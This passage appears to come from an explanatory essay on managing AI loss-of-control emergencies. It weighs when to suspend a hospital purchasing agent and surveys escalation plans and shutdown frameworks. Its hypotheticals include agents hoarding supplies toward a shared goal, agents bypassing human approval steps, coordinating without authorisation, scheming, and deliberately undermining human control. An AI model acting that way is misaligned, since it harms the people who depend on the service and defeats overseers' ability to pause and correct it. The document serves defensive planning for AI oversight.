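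The players wanted to know the cause because the best responses to different causes were incompatible. If China had attacked, they thought the United States might need to mobilise to deter a move against Taiwan. If an AI had acted alone, they thought they would need China's help to lock down networks. But they also identified "no-regret" steps that would help contain the attack whatever its cause, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Most of what they did after that would depend on the cause. The players' discussions are evidence of what officials would want to do, not of whether it would work.

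The main objection to containing a system first is that people may need what it runs. Players in the same exercises questioned whether the government could shut down AI-controlled machinery on a large scale, and wanted to be able to stop particular systems instead. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides emergencies into three classes by the severity of the shutdown they justify. The lowest class allows measures affecting up to a single data centre, and the highest allows widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down power could cut off life support, and considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the highest class because a false alarm would do so much damage.

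A false alarm across many hospitals at once would be worse than the same number of separate false alarms. Suppose a hundred hospitals use the purchasing agent and the same faulty monitor flags all of them. One hospital switching to the telephone delays 30 treatments an hour, but if all hundred switch, they jam the suppliers' lines and each might delay 80. $F$ then rises to 6 and $M$ falls to 4, which raises the threshold to 60%. At a probability of 20%, suspending the agent would therefore be right for a single hospital but not for all hundred at once.

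*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on Charles Perrow's studies of accidents in complex technology. When the parts of a system depend closely on one another and there is little spare time or capacity, people may struggle to understand an error, let alone correct it. Shutting down a hundred agents at once would use up much of the spare capacity that responders need to work out what went wrong.

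The harm from a real shared goal also grows with the number of agents, which weakens this objection. If a hundred agents all hoarded fluid, the clinics would have nowhere else to get it, which would raise $M$ and lower the threshold again. If each goal-pursuing agent delayed 380 treatments an hour instead of 120, $M$ would be 30 and the threshold about 17%, so 20% would again justify suspension. The number of agents alone therefore doesn't determine whether to stop them all.

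A staggered response avoids some of the risk of stopping all the agents at once and some of the risk of leaving them all running. Hospitals with good fallbacks could suspend their agents first, while the others required a person to approve each order and cancellation. Responders could use the time to check whether the agents were reacting to the same faulty data. If the remaining agents began to bypass the approval step, the case for stopping them too would be much stronger.

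Containing first is a sensible default for test runs and for services with a fallback that staff have practised using, but a bad one for an essential service without such a fallback. Preparation can change which default is right. In the example with the telephones down, a backup radio link that made purchasing as fast as by telephone would lower the threshold from 30% to 10%, so the operator could safely suspend the agent much sooner. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that national leaders are more likely to authorise a necessary shutdown if they know its effects will be manageable.

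### What emergency plans decide in advance

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when loss of control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming and deception, and a method for getting technical staff and executives to agree on a response before a critical threshold is crossed. An organisation can also set different responses for different levels of trouble. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades incidents by severity and duration.

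OpenAI's 30-minute rule, under which paged teams pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm, comes closer to setting a threshold. The threshold is very low, which suits the training and test runs the rule was written for, because pausing one mostly wastes computing time. If $F$ were 0.01 and $M$ were 9, a probability of just over 0.1% would justify a pause. A hospital that copied the rule without considering its own $F$ and $M$ could suspend its purchasing agent far too readily.

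OpenAI is also defining which behaviours require escalation. These include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to bypass another company's security. Responders don't need to establish a motive to escalate any of them. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return, and it is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. Since July, it has decided separately for each type of work whether to bring models back, with restrictions on their environment and network access.

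Gruetzemacher's plan depends more heavily on the diagnosis. For accidental loss of control, he recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically and reset quickly, like a trading halt. For an AI that is deliberately undermining human control, he recommends increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone. His accidental category is wider than confusion, since it mainly covers dependence on AI and systems that interact too fast for people to oversee. Responders may not know whether the loss of control they are facing is accidental or deliberate, and he leaves detection and verification outside his framework.

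The operator can avoid this problem by starting with the same pause in either case and using the diagnosis to decide how to lift it. If the stock feed was broken and the agent behaves well in reruns with correct figures, she can restore the agent within the day. If the cancellations remain unexplained, she keeps the agent suspended until the developer investigates further. Gruetzemacher also recommends that systems return in a "safe mode" for checks. For the purchasing agent, this could mean drafting orders for a person to send, with no power to cancel a transfer.

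The hospital should settle most of this before a flood. Its plan could list rough values of $F$ and $M$ for a few situations, such as a flood with working telephones and one without. The plan should name someone on every shift who may suspend the agent without asking permission, and someone else who must approve restarting it. Staff should also practise a full day of purchasing without the agent, because otherwise the hospital can only guess at $F$.
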